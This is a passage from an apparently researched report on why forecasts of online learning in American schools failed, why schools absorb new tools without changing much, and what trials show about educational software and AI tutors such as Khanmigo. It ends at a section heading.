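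Nobody had a good count of the online courses that districts ran for their own pupils, but those courses would have needed about 47 million enrollments for the forecast to come true. In 2017–18, only 58.9% of public high schools offered any course entirely online, according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency. If all schools were the same size, those that did would have had to teach about 85% of their courses online to bring the national share to half. The forecast clearly failed, at least if "online" means entirely online.

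### Why the counting stopped

Horn has noted that researchers stopped collecting the data behind the forecast in 2007. Others kept counting for a few years, but it became harder to decide what to count. Evergreen had published an annual review of online learning since 2004, when nearly all the courses came from state virtual schools or fully online charter schools. Districts then began to run their own courses, and teachers began to mix online lessons with ordinary ones. Watson, Pape and colleagues (2014), in *Keeping Pace with K-12 Digital Learning 2014*, explained that such "blended" teaching had "infinite permutations" and was extremely difficult to study. They replaced "online and blended learning" in the title with "digital learning" and began to track pupils' use of all kinds of software. Gemin and Pape (2017), in *Keeping Pace with K–12 Online Learning 2016*, still had no figure for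 how many pupils attended blended schools.

When the book came out, Andrew Zucker, a researcher who had helped evaluate one of the first online high schools, complained in *Lost in Cyberspace* (2008) that it used "computer-based learning" and "courses delivered online" interchangeably. Nearly all online high-school courses had a human teacher, so if the forecast was about those courses, it would require roughly half of all high-school teachers to work online. The forecast could instead have been about courses taught by software, but those hardly existed.

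This was a problem for the curve as well as the wording. The enrollments that had grown 22-fold were mostly in courses with teachers. The forecast was that growth would continue because computers would make teaching cheaper and fit it to each pupil, but these were advantages of software, not of the courses that had grown. Florida's virtual school, the largest in the country, received 11% more per course for instruction and administration than an ordinary school.

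The definition also loosened as the deadline approached. In the 2013 Education Next article *Data Support Disruption Theory As Online, Blended Learning Grow*, Horn described the prediction as half of all courses online "in some form or fashion", and said that the original calculations had pointed to mostly blended courses. *A response to whether online learning is disrupting education* (Frost, 2011) had warned that the answer would depend on how people defined online learning. In the comments, Frost wrote that he suspected the most inclusive definition of blended learning would bring the total to 50% well before 2019.

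A few weeks before the forecast's deadline, Horn (2019) revisited it in *Hype, Hope and Humblepie for Predictions About Digital Learning*. He cited a survey in which 35% of teachers said they used education technology daily and another 23% said they used it most days. He took this as a sign of movement in the predicted direction, but added that it was "hardly confirmation that our prediction was correct". His caution was justified, because the combined 58% measures how many teachers use any software at all, while the forecast of 50% was about online courses. A teacher who shows a short video every morning counts in the survey, even though the course is not online.

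Horn was more interested in whether software had helped schools adapt teaching to individual pupils. He thought the results had fallen short of this hope, and few forecasters go back to a famous prediction to report such a disappointment. Only 39% of the teachers surveyed and 31% of the parents believed that schools regularly adapted teaching in this way.

John Watson, who had worked on Evergreen's reports, argued in *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right* (2019) that *Disrupting Class* was wrong to predict that new providers would overtake ordinary schools, but right that ordinary schools would be slow to make full use of the technology. This verdict is generous to the theory, because many people who had never heard of disruptive innovation also expected schools to change slowly. The theory's distinctive claim was that outsiders would take over, and the 50% forecast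 depended on it.

### A longer series can mislead too

Forecasters had more data for colleges. Farmer (2013), in *MOOCs*, applied the same S-curve method to the share of American college students taking at least one online course, which had risen from 9.6% in 2002 to 31.1% in 2011. The extended curve reached 50% in 2015 or 2016. Farmer wrote that the close match between the early projection and the later data "validates the use of the S-curve model".

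In autumn 2017 the share was about 33%, according to Digital Learning Collaborative's *Post-secondary online learning is more developed than K-12*. Farmer's curve would have given about 54%. The curve was based on a different survey, so the share may have risen slightly more than these figures suggest, but it was still far below half. It passed half in 2020 because the pandemic closed campuses, which no curve fitted to the years before 2012 could have predicted.

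This series was much better than the one for schools because it covered nine years and online study had already reached almost a third of students. An adoption curve only starts to show its ceiling when growth slows. Annual growth in online study fell from 21% in 2009 to 9% in 2011, which a forecaster could have read as a bad year or as the first sign of a ceiling. The second reading turned out to be closer, at least until the pandemic.

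### Schools that offer a course and pupils who take it

Some adoption curves rise quickly because they measure access rather than the use that forecasters are trying to predict. In the 2007–08 survey that Reilly cites, about 70% of the responding districts had at least one pupil in an online course. Only about 2% of pupils nationally were taking an online or blended course that year. Both figures were probably about right, but someone who saw only the first could conclude that online learning had nearly finished spreading.

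The gap between the share of schools and the share of pupils using a technology is largely arithmetic. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking an online course. The chance that at least one pupil does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A survey of such schools would report that 63% "have online learning", even though only one pupil in a thousand was taking a course. The share of schools will therefore approach its ceiling long before anyone knows whether most pupils will take online courses.

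In 2013, Horn cited a survey of Californian districts and charter schools. Among respondents that taught high-school grades, 73% had pupils who learned online. He acknowledged that the survey could not settle whether the forecast for 2019 was on track, but took the spread of online learning as support for the theory. The 73% figure does not measure how much those pupils learned online. Figures for school internet access had a similar limitation, since a connected classroom could go for weeks without anyone using the connection. Surveys that ask whether a pupil has ever tried an AI tutor will have it too.

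### The first pupils were unusual

A curve also misleads if the first people to adopt a technology have needs that most people don't share. Christensen and his co-authors thought online courses benefited from starting with pupils who had no alternative. In 2002–03, a third of American schools offered no Advanced Placement (AP) classes, which are college-level courses taught in high school. Enrollments in the online AP courses sold by Apex Learning rose from 8,400 in 2003–04 to 30,200 three years later. Other early users of online courses were pupils who needed to repeat a class they had failed, pupils in small rural schools, and children taught at home.

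For pupils who had no other way to take a subject, an online course only had to be better than nothing. Pupils who already had a good chemistry teacher had much less reason to switch. The early growth therefore reflected how quickly unserved pupils were finding courses, and it was little evidence of whether other pupils would want them. Once most unserved pupils had a course, growth would slow unless online courses became good enough to compete with ordinary classes.

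The forecasters expected this improvement. They accepted that the courses worked best with motivated pupils, and said growth would continue only if the software became more engaging and served other kinds of learners better. Zucker doubted that it would. He thought the neediest pupils, including those about to drop out, were unlikely to teach themselves at a computer at home, however good the program was. The 50% forecast did not allow for the chance that he was right.

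The MOOC companies had the same problem, because their first students were the most likely to return.

### When the deadline moves

When a technology falls behind its curve, two simple explanations are that the midpoint is later than the forecaster thought or that the ceiling is lower. Promoters nearly always prefer the first, because it lets them keep the original prediction. Edison and Negroponte both did this, and Christensen did so more cautiously. In a 2013 paper with Horn and Heather Staker, he still expected online teaching to replace the ordinary high-school classroom "over the long term", but no longer gave a year. Reilly quotes their remark that the wait might be "quite long". *While K–12 Schools Resist, Digital Learning Disrupts Higher Education*, an editorial in Education Next, reported that Christensen and Horn stood by the 2019 date, but the editorial itself judged that date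 out of reach.

Growth rates can help distinguish a late start from a lower ceiling. If a technology started late, its share should still be growing at the original rate, whereas a lower ceiling should slow growth while the share is still small. Federal counts of distance courses grew by about 29% a year between 2004–05 and 2009–10. Growth then averaged about 20% a year up to Evergreen's estimate for 2014–15, when fully online schools were growing by only about 6%. The sources counted slightly different things, but growth was slowing when only about one course in twenty was online. This suggests a low ceiling more than a late start, and a forecaster could have seen it by 2015.

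Commercial forecasts had shorter deadlines but were no more accurate. In 2009 the research firm Ambient Insight predicted that 10.5 million American pupils would attend classes online by 2014, but about 3 million did. Horn had welcomed the firm's forecast as a sign that his own was no longer the only bold one. But forecasts that extend the same early growth are not independent, so their agreement should add little confidence.

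### How long schools usually take

Forecasters can also estimate the speed of a curve from past innovations. From the 1930s to the 1950s, Paul Mort, an education researcher at Columbia University's Teachers College, studied how new practices spread through American schools. He found that a new practice typically took about fifteen years to reach 3% of school systems. It then spread rapidly for about twenty years, and the last systems adopted it later still. The whole process took about half a century. Kindergartens, for example, spread between about 1900 and 1950.

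Later researchers found much faster cases. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* compares kindergartens with driver training, which spread in about 18 years from 1935, and modern mathematics, which took about five years from 1958. The mathematics figure comes from Richard Carlson's study of school superintendents around Pittsburgh and may not hold for the whole country. Federal money and national alarm about Soviet science also helped modern mathematics spread. Many schools dropped it in the 1970s, so a practice can spread quickly without lasting.

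Mort's half-century is therefore a poor rule for any particular technology. It also describes only practices that schools eventually adopted, so a forecaster who applies it to a new machine assumes that the machine will succeed and asks only when. Such a sample would exclude teaching machines, because they never spread far enough to have a completion date.

Online courses spread among schools somewhat faster than Mort's timetable. Utah opened its Electronic High School in 1994, and 23 years later most American high schools offered at least one online course, but pupils still took only a tiny share of their courses online. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a similar split between arrival and use across countries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They studied 25 technologies over two centuries, including steamships, telephones and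 the internet, and separated two things that a single adoption curve mixes together: the *lag* between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and the *intensity* of use, meaning how much people there use it once it has arrived.

Comin and Mestieri compared the paths that the same technology followed in different countries to separate when it arrived from how intensively people used it. A later arrival moves the whole path to the right, while less intensive use makes it lower. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to, so the gap in arrival times with rich countries has shrunk. But people in poor countries use these technologies much less than people in rich countries do, and that gap has grown.

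Poverty explains much of the low intensity of use in the country data, in a way that it can't for an American high school, but the distinction between access and intensity of use still applies well to schools. Forecasters need a separate curve for each, because evidence that each new device reaches schools sooner than the last is a good reason to forecast early access but not to predict that pupils will use it more.

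### When a slow start looks like failure

People who know this history can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a technology because it has hardly spread. According to Farmer, Patrick Suppes predicted in the 1960s that 15% of college students would be taking online courses by 1980, but almost none were. The share didn't reach 15% until 2005, but it then doubled in about six years.

Seymour Papert made a similar error about access. Reilly notes that in 1984 Papert expected school computers for each pupil to be common by 1990. American schools took about thirty years longer, and for most of that time nobody could have predicted from their slow progress how quickly districts would buy laptops during the pandemic.

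Adoption that follows a logistic curve starts slowly, so early judgments of failure are tempting. In the version with a 100% ceiling, online courses would have gone from almost nothing to 1% in seven years, then from 1% to 67% in the next twelve. Extending the same early figures in a straight line would have given a forecast of under 3% for 2019. Christensen and his co-authors warned against that method, and they had a point, since the share was already above 3% by the middle of the 2010s, but the straight line was still much closer to the actual share than their curve.

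In January 2020, shortly after Christensen's death, Reason's *Whatever Happened to the Classroom of the Future?* examined what had gone wrong with Christensen's prediction. The earlier data did not indicate that courses would move online two months later, or that schools would then return to their classrooms.

A technology with a small share of use after several years may be about to spread widely, or it may stay small permanently. Classroom internet access and online courses both started from a share of a few percent or less, but only internet access reached most classrooms within a few years. A forecaster with only the early numbers could not have told which of the two would spread. It would have helped more to know that the government was about to pay for the internet connections, and that most pupils already had a teacher for the courses offered online.

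## Why do schools take in new tools without changing much?

By 2021 almost every American pupil had a computer, but most lessons still had one teacher in charge of a class of children the same age. This is an example of *institutional inertia*, the tendency of organizations to keep their routines, roles and rules when a new tool arrives. Researchers disagree about why it happens in schools. Some blame teachers' working conditions, some blame the way schools divide up time and pupils, and others blame politics. The cause matters for forecasts because an obstacle that kept radio out of lessons may not keep out a chatbot.

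### Tools that suit a class of thirty

Cuban (1996) argues in *Techno-Reformers and Classroom Teachers* that teachers choose tools sensibly. They ask whether they can learn to use a machine quickly, whether it often breaks down, who will repair it, whether pupils will gain enough to justify the effort, and whether it will make the class harder to control. Most teachers adopted the overhead projector, the photocopier and the videocassette recorder, but only a small fraction made much use of film, radio, television or computers.

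The video recorder is good evidence for this view because it showed much the same material as film and school television but was easier to use. Teachers no longer had to thread a projector or plan the day around a broadcast. They could stop the tape to ask a question and play the same ten minutes to the next class. Recorders also became cheap, so convenience was not the only difference, but teachers evidently had no deep objection to moving pictures.

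Teachers' working conditions made convenience important. In the late 1990s a typical American high-school teacher taught five classes a day, prepared at least three different lessons for them and saw about 140 pupils, according to *The Technology Puzzle* (Cuban, 1999). Few schools could afford a technician on site, so a crashed server could ruin several lessons in a row.

Workload and discipline are a weaker explanation for Stanford's professors, most of whom never used a computer in class either, even though they taught fewer hours and had no unruly teenagers to control. *The Truth About Technology* (Cuban, 1993) offers a second reason: most adults believe that teaching means telling and learning means listening, and a lecturer who believes this has little reason to have students use computers in class.

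In the same article, Cuban used his explanation to forecast what schools would look like in 2000. He expected schools built around computers to remain rare and "hybrids", in which teachers mixed whole-class lessons with computer work in small groups, to spread slowly. In a more pessimistic scenario, schools would use computers mainly to support what they already did. Computer-centered schools did stay rare, but what he saw in Silicon Valley classrooms around 2000 fit the pessimistic scenario better, so even the best-known skeptic's forecast was slightly too optimistic.

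### The grammar of schooling

In 1994 the historians David Tyack and William Tobin gave the name "grammar of schooling" to "the regular structures and rules that organize the work of instruction". Their examples, excerpted in NCEE's *The Grammar of Schooling*, include fixed periods, separate subjects and sorting pupils into classes. Reformers have tried periods of varying length, courses that merge several subjects, teams of teachers instead of one teacher per room, and schools without grade levels. Few of these experiments lasted long.

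High-school credits are part of this grammar. American schools award them largely for hours spent in class, and colleges have long required them for admission. In the 1930s, the organizers of an experiment called the Eight-Year Study persuaded 284 colleges to waive these requirements for pupils from participating schools (Carnegie Foundation, 2025) and accept them on their principals' recommendation. The schools then tried many new courses and timetables, but most of the changes had faded by about 1950. By then the waiver had ended and the Second World War had intervened, so it is hard to tell whether the schools reverted because of the credit rules or for some deeper reason.

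In *The Dynamic Tension at the Core of the Grammar of Schooling*, Labaree admits, after years of teaching the idea of a grammar, that it can also become circular. If people call a practice part of the grammar because it resists change, they can't then use the grammar to explain why it resists change. He asks why schools have kept age grades when most American states have outlawed corporal punishment, which was once just as routine. He answers that a practice lasts if it serves a purpose the public cares about and also makes a school easier to run. Age grades seemed fair because teachers could compare nine-year-olds with other nine-year-olds, and they let teachers give the whole class one lesson.

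Schools have repaired this system many times without giving it up. By 1919 pupils in Philadelphia were taking ten years on average to complete eight grades, because schools made those who failed repeat a year. Schools then began to promote pupils with their age group whatever their results, found the mixed classes hard to teach, and sorted pupils into tracks by ability.

Courtney and Mann (2020), in *Thinking with ‘lexical’ features to reconceptualize the ‘grammar’ of schooling*, also criticize Tyack and Tobin for describing the pattern without explaining it. They look for the cause in ideas that dominate a whole society, such as efficiency or free markets, and add that a practice can outlive the idea that produced it. Their explanation may be true, but it would not help anyone forecast which practice will disappear next. Labaree's two conditions are more useful because a forecaster can check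 them before a reform begins.

### Old lessons on new equipment

Reich thinks teachers need time to discover what a tool is good for. In the interview with the Ryan Institute on Complexity, he describes teachers copying the same notes from chalkboards to whiteboards, then to transparencies and digital projectors. He says they can invent new ways of teaching with enough time, support and coaching, but this seldom happens when a school simply installs software.

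The school closures of 2020 fit this account. In *Failure to Disrupt*, a talk he gave that year, Reich says the two main technologies of the pandemic were video calls and software for passing documents back and forth, both decades old. Professors moved from their lecterns to a camera at home and went on teaching in roughly the same way.

Sal Khan's experience is a better test, because it did not begin in an emergency. In 2011 he proposed that pupils should learn mathematics mainly from online videos and exercises at their own speed, leaving class time for projects. By 2019 he had opened a private school, found that some of this was harder than it sounded, and was recommending ordinary teaching four days a week and Khan Academy's exercises on the fifth. Reich points out that teachers in Pittsburgh had settled on using another tutoring program about one day a week in the 1990s.

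Clayton Christensen and Michael Horn called it "cramming" when schools add a technology to the old classroom and get little from it. Arnett (2020), in *Has online learning really disrupted K–12 education in the US?*, cites a survey in which 60% of educators rarely or never used adaptive software to let pupils learn at their own pace. They used it mainly to help pupils catch up or give them extra work. Arnett compares such schools to factories that gained little from electric motors until managers rearranged the machines.

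Arnett doesn't blame teachers, because any reasonably successful school would be foolish to scrap its grades, timetable and teaching roles all at once for an unproven method. He therefore expects new models to come from outside ordinary schools, perhaps over another two decades, while Reich thinks ordinary schools can develop them slowly. Online courses partly support Arnett's view, since they grew first where pupils had no alternative but have not replaced ordinary classes.

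### Unions and local politics

The political scientists Terry Moe and John Chubb mostly blamed teachers' unions. In *Liberating Learning* (2009), they argued that technology could let schools employ fewer teachers, so unions had good reason to use their political power against it. They expected this resistance to fail eventually, partly because online teachers would work far apart and be harder to organize.

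Politics clearly affects how much online teaching is available, as Florida's generously funded virtual school shows. But unions are probably not the main obstacle to changing the classroom, because classrooms look much the same where unions are weak. Texas and North Carolina forbid school districts to bargain collectively with teachers, and most American private schools have no union. Nearly all schools in both groups still group students by age, follow timetables and put a teacher in front of each class.

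Local democracy is a more convincing political explanation. Cohen and Mehta (2017), in *Why Reform Sometimes Succeeds*, note that a reformer in the United States has to win over thousands of districts, most of them run by elected boards. Voters who dislike a new way of teaching can stop it. Reforms that appeal to a minority have often survived in what Cohen and Mehta call niches, such as the International Baccalaureate program within public schools and Montessori schools, which are mostly outside the public system.

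### Care, motivation and certificates

Parents also rely on schools to look after their children during the working day. Software can explain fractions to a seven-year-old, but an adult still has to supervise the child. *Sesame Street* taught children at home, but only for an hour at a time, and someone was already looking after them. In *Ed-Tech Skeptic Larry Cuban Finds New Perspective* (Herold, 2017), Cuban attributed much of the stability of classroom practice to another of the school's jobs, socializing children.

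Pupils also need a reason to work. Reich says most pupils care little about the subjects they study but a great deal about their teachers and classmates. He is fairly hopeful about software that comments on pupils' writing, but some teachers tell him their pupils want comments from a person they know. Software designers have added buttons that offer extra help or simpler text, but Reich says the pupils who need them most are the least likely to press them.

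Finally, schools issue certificates that colleges and employers trust. A teacher preparing pupils for an exam will be slow to adopt a tool that teaches something the exam doesn't test, however well the tool teaches it. Free online courses offered good lectures, but most employers still asked for a degree.

Practical obstacles also slow schools down. Administrators usually bought classroom machines without consulting the teachers who were supposed to use them. Cuban wrote in 1993 that districts had learned to be cautious because the televisions and language laboratories they had put in schools were often obsolete, broken or unused in less than ten years. In *What's Holding Educators Back From Adopting AI?*, Prothero (2026) reports that experts name lack of training and teachers' own hesitancy as barriers to AI. Michigan Virtual's *AI in Education* (2026) adds limited time and unclear policies.

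More training would probably help, but Peru's laptop program gives little reason to expect much from training alone. The United States has about 3.5 million teachers, and Reich doubts that the few hours of AI training most of them get could transform their work.

### Have schools really stayed the same?

Audrey Watters objects that all these explanations wrongly assume schools have changed little. On Hack Education (2015), she collects claims that American schools still follow a 19th-century "factory model", including one by the head of the online-course company edX that education had not changed in hundreds of years. She replies that the schools most like factories disappeared long ago. In the monitorial schools of the early 19th century, one teacher supervised hundreds of pupils in a huge room. The pupils sat in groups of about thirty, arranged by reading level, and more advanced pupils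 taught the rest. Reformers replaced this system with trained teachers, partly because they thought it was too mechanical.

In *The Quest for an “Automatic Teacher”*, his review of Watters's book, Horn answers that early 20th-century reformers did copy factory management, along with its enthusiasm for measurement and standard tests. The two claims are compatible because they concern different periods. But Watters's history refutes the idea that nobody has ever changed how schools work.

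The growth of high schools changed education more than any teaching machine has. According to VICE's *The History of the Future of High School*, also by Watters, about one in ten Americans aged 14 to 17 attended high school in 1900, seven in ten in 1940 and nine in ten in 1980. Schools added courses from physics to typing and driving, and later admitted disabled pupils they had once turned away.

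Cohen and Mehta describe other changes that lasted. Between 1910 and 1930, clubs, sports and school newspapers went from rare to nearly universal. Age grades were themselves a successful 19th-century reform, and publishers supplied graded textbooks to go with them. These changes spread because they solved problems that teachers or parents already knew they had, and teachers could carry them out with skills they already had. Attempts to make lessons more intellectually demanding required new skills, and mostly survived only in niches.

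Teaching has also changed, but more slowly. Cuban found that teachers in the 1890s taught the whole class at once, while a century later elementary teachers also used small groups and individual work. In an interview with The MIT Press Reader, Watters complains that office software has narrowed schoolwork to documents, spreadsheets, slides and now podcasts. If she is right, computers have changed what pupils do, but not in the way their promoters hoped.

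Seymour Papert drew a similar distinction in *Why School Reform Is Impossible*, after reading Tyack and Cuban's history of reform. He agreed that people who try to impose a new design on schools will probably fail, but thought schools could still evolve in important ways. This is more modest than his prediction that the computer would blow up the school, and it fits the evidence better.

The dispute is therefore largely about what counts as change. Since 1900, American schools have changed a great deal in whom they teach, which subjects they offer and how they treat pupils. The practice of putting one adult in charge of a class has changed much less. Most of the failed predictions about technology were that this practice would end.

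### Which uses of AI should spread quickly?

The explanations lead to different expectations about AI.

| If the main cause is… | These uses should spread quickly | These uses should spread slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' working conditions | Drafting lessons, worksheets and emails outside class | Thirty pupils talking to separate chatbots during a lesson |
| The grammar of schooling | Writing and marking tests within existing subjects and grades | Letting pupils move up whenever they master a topic |
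| Lack of time to develop new practices | Faster versions of familiar tasks, such as translating letters to parents | New kinds of lessons, except where teachers get time and coaching |
| Cramming into old classrooms | Tutoring at night, home education, and courses a small school can't staff | Redesigned core lessons in ordinary schools |
| Unions | Tools that save teachers work | Tools that reduce the number of teachers, except where unions are weak |
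| Care, motivation and certificates | Extra practice and explanations for pupils who already want to learn | Young children learning without an adult, and qualifications based on unsupervised work |

Every explanation in the table is compatible with teachers quickly taking up AI to plan lessons, so the popularity of lesson planners doesn't show which is right. The spread of schools where pupils advance at their own pace would be better evidence. If unions are the main obstacle, such schools should become common first in states with weak teachers' unions, like Texas. If the grammar of schooling is the obstacle, they should remain rare even there. If Christensen was right, they should first attract families who have already left ordinary schools.

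Special education is another place to look for early change. *Limits on the Impact of Educational Reform* (Labaree, 2022) summarizes Cuban's 1988 argument that reformers have had more success with programs for pupils outside the ordinary curriculum than with the main academic program. The teachers Reich has spoken to are especially enthusiastic about using AI to adapt materials for pupils with different abilities.

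The best early evidence about what schools are doing with AI comes from interviews by Reich, the journalist Jesse Dukes and their team. *A Guide to AI in Schools* (Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 90 interviews with American teachers, administrators and students. The total later reached about 120, including over 85 teachers and school leaders and over 35 students, according to KQED.

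One computer science teacher used AI to modify lessons, which left more time for pupils with special needs. A fifth-grade teacher drafted lesson plans with it to save time. A pupil at a large urban high school said classmates photographed mathematics problems for an AI system to solve. Some copied the answer, while others worked backward from it to understand the method.

In *What a Guide to AI in Schools Reveals (and What It Can’t)*, Mishra reports that Dukes couldn't think of one educator who had "really transformed what they're doing with AI". The guide can't show how common any practice is, because its editors deliberately chose conflicting opinions. But Dukes was talking about all the interviews, and enthusiasts are probably overrepresented among people who agree to discuss AI with a researcher. If any of them had reinvented their teaching, he would probably have heard about it.

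But the interviews began in 2023, when the software was far weaker than it is now and teachers had barely started to use it. Reich compares writing a guide to AI in schools in 2025 to writing a guide to aviation in 1905. More recent evidence still supports the same conclusion. In *Despite rapid AI adoption, ‘Rip Van Winkle’ would still recognize the classroom*, Horn (2026) says schools are aggressively adopting the latest technology for the first time in his memory, but he thinks they are using it to run the old classroom more efficiently.

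Schools have had less control over pupils' use of AI than over earlier tools. "There is no procurement process," Reich says in Edutopia's *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School* (2025). Teachers could keep earlier machines out of their lessons by leaving them in a cupboard, but they can't do that with a chatbot on a pupil's phone. Teachers' choices about which tools to adopt therefore explain little about how pupils use AI for homework.

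The need for trustworthy certificates explains more of what has happened since. Many teachers have moved writing back into the classroom and onto paper because they could no longer tell who had written an essay at home. At one Chicago high school, teachers spend their own money on software that replays how a pupil typed a document. Some pupils get around it by asking ChatGPT for an essay and typing it out at a believable speed. Reich thinks it quite possible that American teachers now set millions fewer minutes of homework than a few years ago. If so, AI has already changed schoolwork considerably, though no school set out to do this.

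## Do teaching technologies improve learning, and do AI tutors do better?

Educational software usually raises test scores a little. AI tutors have done better in several supervised trials, and in one large experiment they matched human tutors. But in the longest trial in ordinary schools so far, pupils seldom talked to the AI tutor and gained about as much as other pupils had from the same practice software without it.

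### The promise of two standard deviations

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to 1984, when the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations higher than pupils in an ordinary class, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 98th. Few school systems can afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) still cites this "two-sigma problem" as a reason for testing AI tutors.

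Bloom took his figure from small experiments by two of his doctoral students. The experiments lasted about three weeks, and the tests covered only what the pupils had just studied. The tutored pupils also took regular quizzes and corrected their mistakes before moving on, which the ordinary class did not. Classes that worked this way without tutors gained about 1 SD, so tutoring accounted for only about half of Bloom's figure.

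Sal Khan cited Bloom in a TED talk in spring 2023, shortly after Khan Academy released an AI tutor called Khanmigo. Without giving a deadline, he forecast "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", in which every student on the planet would have an AI tutor.

In April 2023 Bill Gates told an education conference that within 18 months AI would be helping pupils with their reading and giving them feedback on their writing. By October 2024 any pupil with an internet connection could ask a free chatbot to explain a difficult passage or comment on an essay, so he was right about access. A CNBC headline had turned his remark into a prediction that chatbots would teach children to read within 18 months, which did not happen. Neither the remark nor the headline specified a measurable learning gain.

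### What tutors and software achieved before chatbots

Later researchers measured much smaller effects than Bloom's. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average gain from human tutoring in randomized trials at about 0.3 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. They put the gain from mathematics practice software, which chooses exercises to suit each pupil and shows prewritten hints, at 0.05 to 0.20 SD.

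These gains are respectable for education. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomized trials of all kinds of educational programs, with a median effect of 0.10 SD. Software therefore often does as well as other things schools try, and it costs far less than a tutor. Intensive tutoring can cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year.

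In a recent English trial with a typical result, *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) tested Maths-Whizz, a program that adapts its lessons to each child, with 10,369 pupils in 63 schools. Pupils were supposed to use it for 45 to 60 minutes a week. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trial, they averaged 32 minutes and made one extra month's progress in mathematics, which is between 0.05 and 0.09 SD on the foundation's usual scale.

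"Months of progress" are not a reliable way to compare trials, because researchers convert effect sizes into months at different rates. The sponsor of an American study equated 0.11 SD with three months. Google's researchers equated 0.258 SD in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years, because pupils in poorer countries typically gain less in a year of school. At the American sponsor's rate, 0.258 SD would be only seven months.

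### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

The best evidence on AI tutoring in ordinary schools comes from Oreopoulos and Low's trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other software.

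Khanmigo asked questions and offered hints about the problem on the screen instead of giving pupils the answer, and pupils could open it with one click. The researchers removed most of the obstacles that had kept earlier machines out of lessons. The software was free, the timetable had room for it, and a teacher was present.

Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.02 SD more than the others in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and about 0.08 SD more in the second. The average across both years was 0.06 SD a year. These figures include pupils who stopped using the program because they had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a pupil who took part for the whole second year gained 0.14 SD.

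The first-year figure is below the range for older software, and the others are within it. Each hour of practice added about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor, Khanmigo, had estimated about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. A forecaster could have predicted the Tennessee result from the results for the old software alone.

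This may be because pupils often practiced without using Khanmigo. Of the 563 pupils with detailed logs in the second year, 96% sent it at least one message, but the median pupil sent none on two-thirds of the days they practiced. A tutor should be most useful when a pupil makes a mistake, yet the median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made one.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
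|---|---|
| Short answers to its questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Jokes, chat and other unrelated messages | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret. A pupil who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible, or may be giving a good reply to a question Khanmigo asked. It is more informative that only about one in seven of the pupils' messages contained a question about mathematics or a step of reasoning.

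The trial could not establish whether Khanmigo added anything to Khan Academy, because every pupil in the program had both. A third group with Khan Academy alone would have settled the matter. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, wrote that the tutor "didn't add anything", which is probably close to the truth. Within the program, pupils who mastered more skills gained more, but chatting more with Khanmigo did not predict larger gains once the researchers controlled for skills mastered. The pupils chose how much to chat, so this is only weak evidence about what the chats contributed.

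The program costs about $15 per pupil per year, so even a gain of 0.06 SD may be good value for a school that already staffs remedial lessons. But that is only about a fifth of the average gain from human tutoring and about 3% of the gain Bloom reported.

### The few pupils who do the recommended practice

Low use was a problem long before AI. Software suppliers usually recommend a weekly amount of practice, and their studies often report impressive gains among pupils who do that much. In a 2024 article, Laurence Holt called the weakness of such studies the "5 percent problem", because only about 5% of pupils typically use the software as recommended.

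This can make a program look far better than it is. Suppose 5% of pupils do the recommended practice and gain 0.3 SD, while the other 95% gain nothing. The average gain for the school is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015 SD, which almost no trial could detect. The program may not even have caused the 0.3 SD gain, because pupils who practice every week without much prompting are likely to be motivated and would have improved anyway.

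Two Stanford trials of an AI reading tutor show that scheduling time for it can achieve little. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) covers 355 elementary-school pupils in two American districts, whose schools were supposed to give them at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among pupils who worked on their own, average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Around four in ten in the first district and nearly half in the second never used the tutor. Those who did use it tended to be better readers already and were less likely to need special education.

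The researchers randomly gave some pupils a human helper, who encouraged them and dealt with technical trouble but did not teach reading. In one district the helpers were staff of an after-school program, and in the other they were middle-school pupils. The helpers raised average use of the AI tutor by one minute a week in the first district and about four in the second, leaving it far below the 30 minutes the supplier recommended. The extra minutes produced no detectable gain in reading. All the pupils had access to the tutor, so the trials tested the helpers and can't show whether the tutor would work for a child who used it as recommended.

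Better design may get more pupils to use a program. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a mathematics program called Goblins, which was available to 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who solved fewer or none.

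Goblins seems to have reached some pupils whom software usually misses, including those learning English. But two problems a week is very little use, and only 6% of pupils met the usual standard of half an hour a week, so by that standard the 5 percent problem remained. Pupils were not randomly assigned to Goblins, so the 0.11 SD may partly reflect how motivated they were.

### Trials in which AI tutors did well

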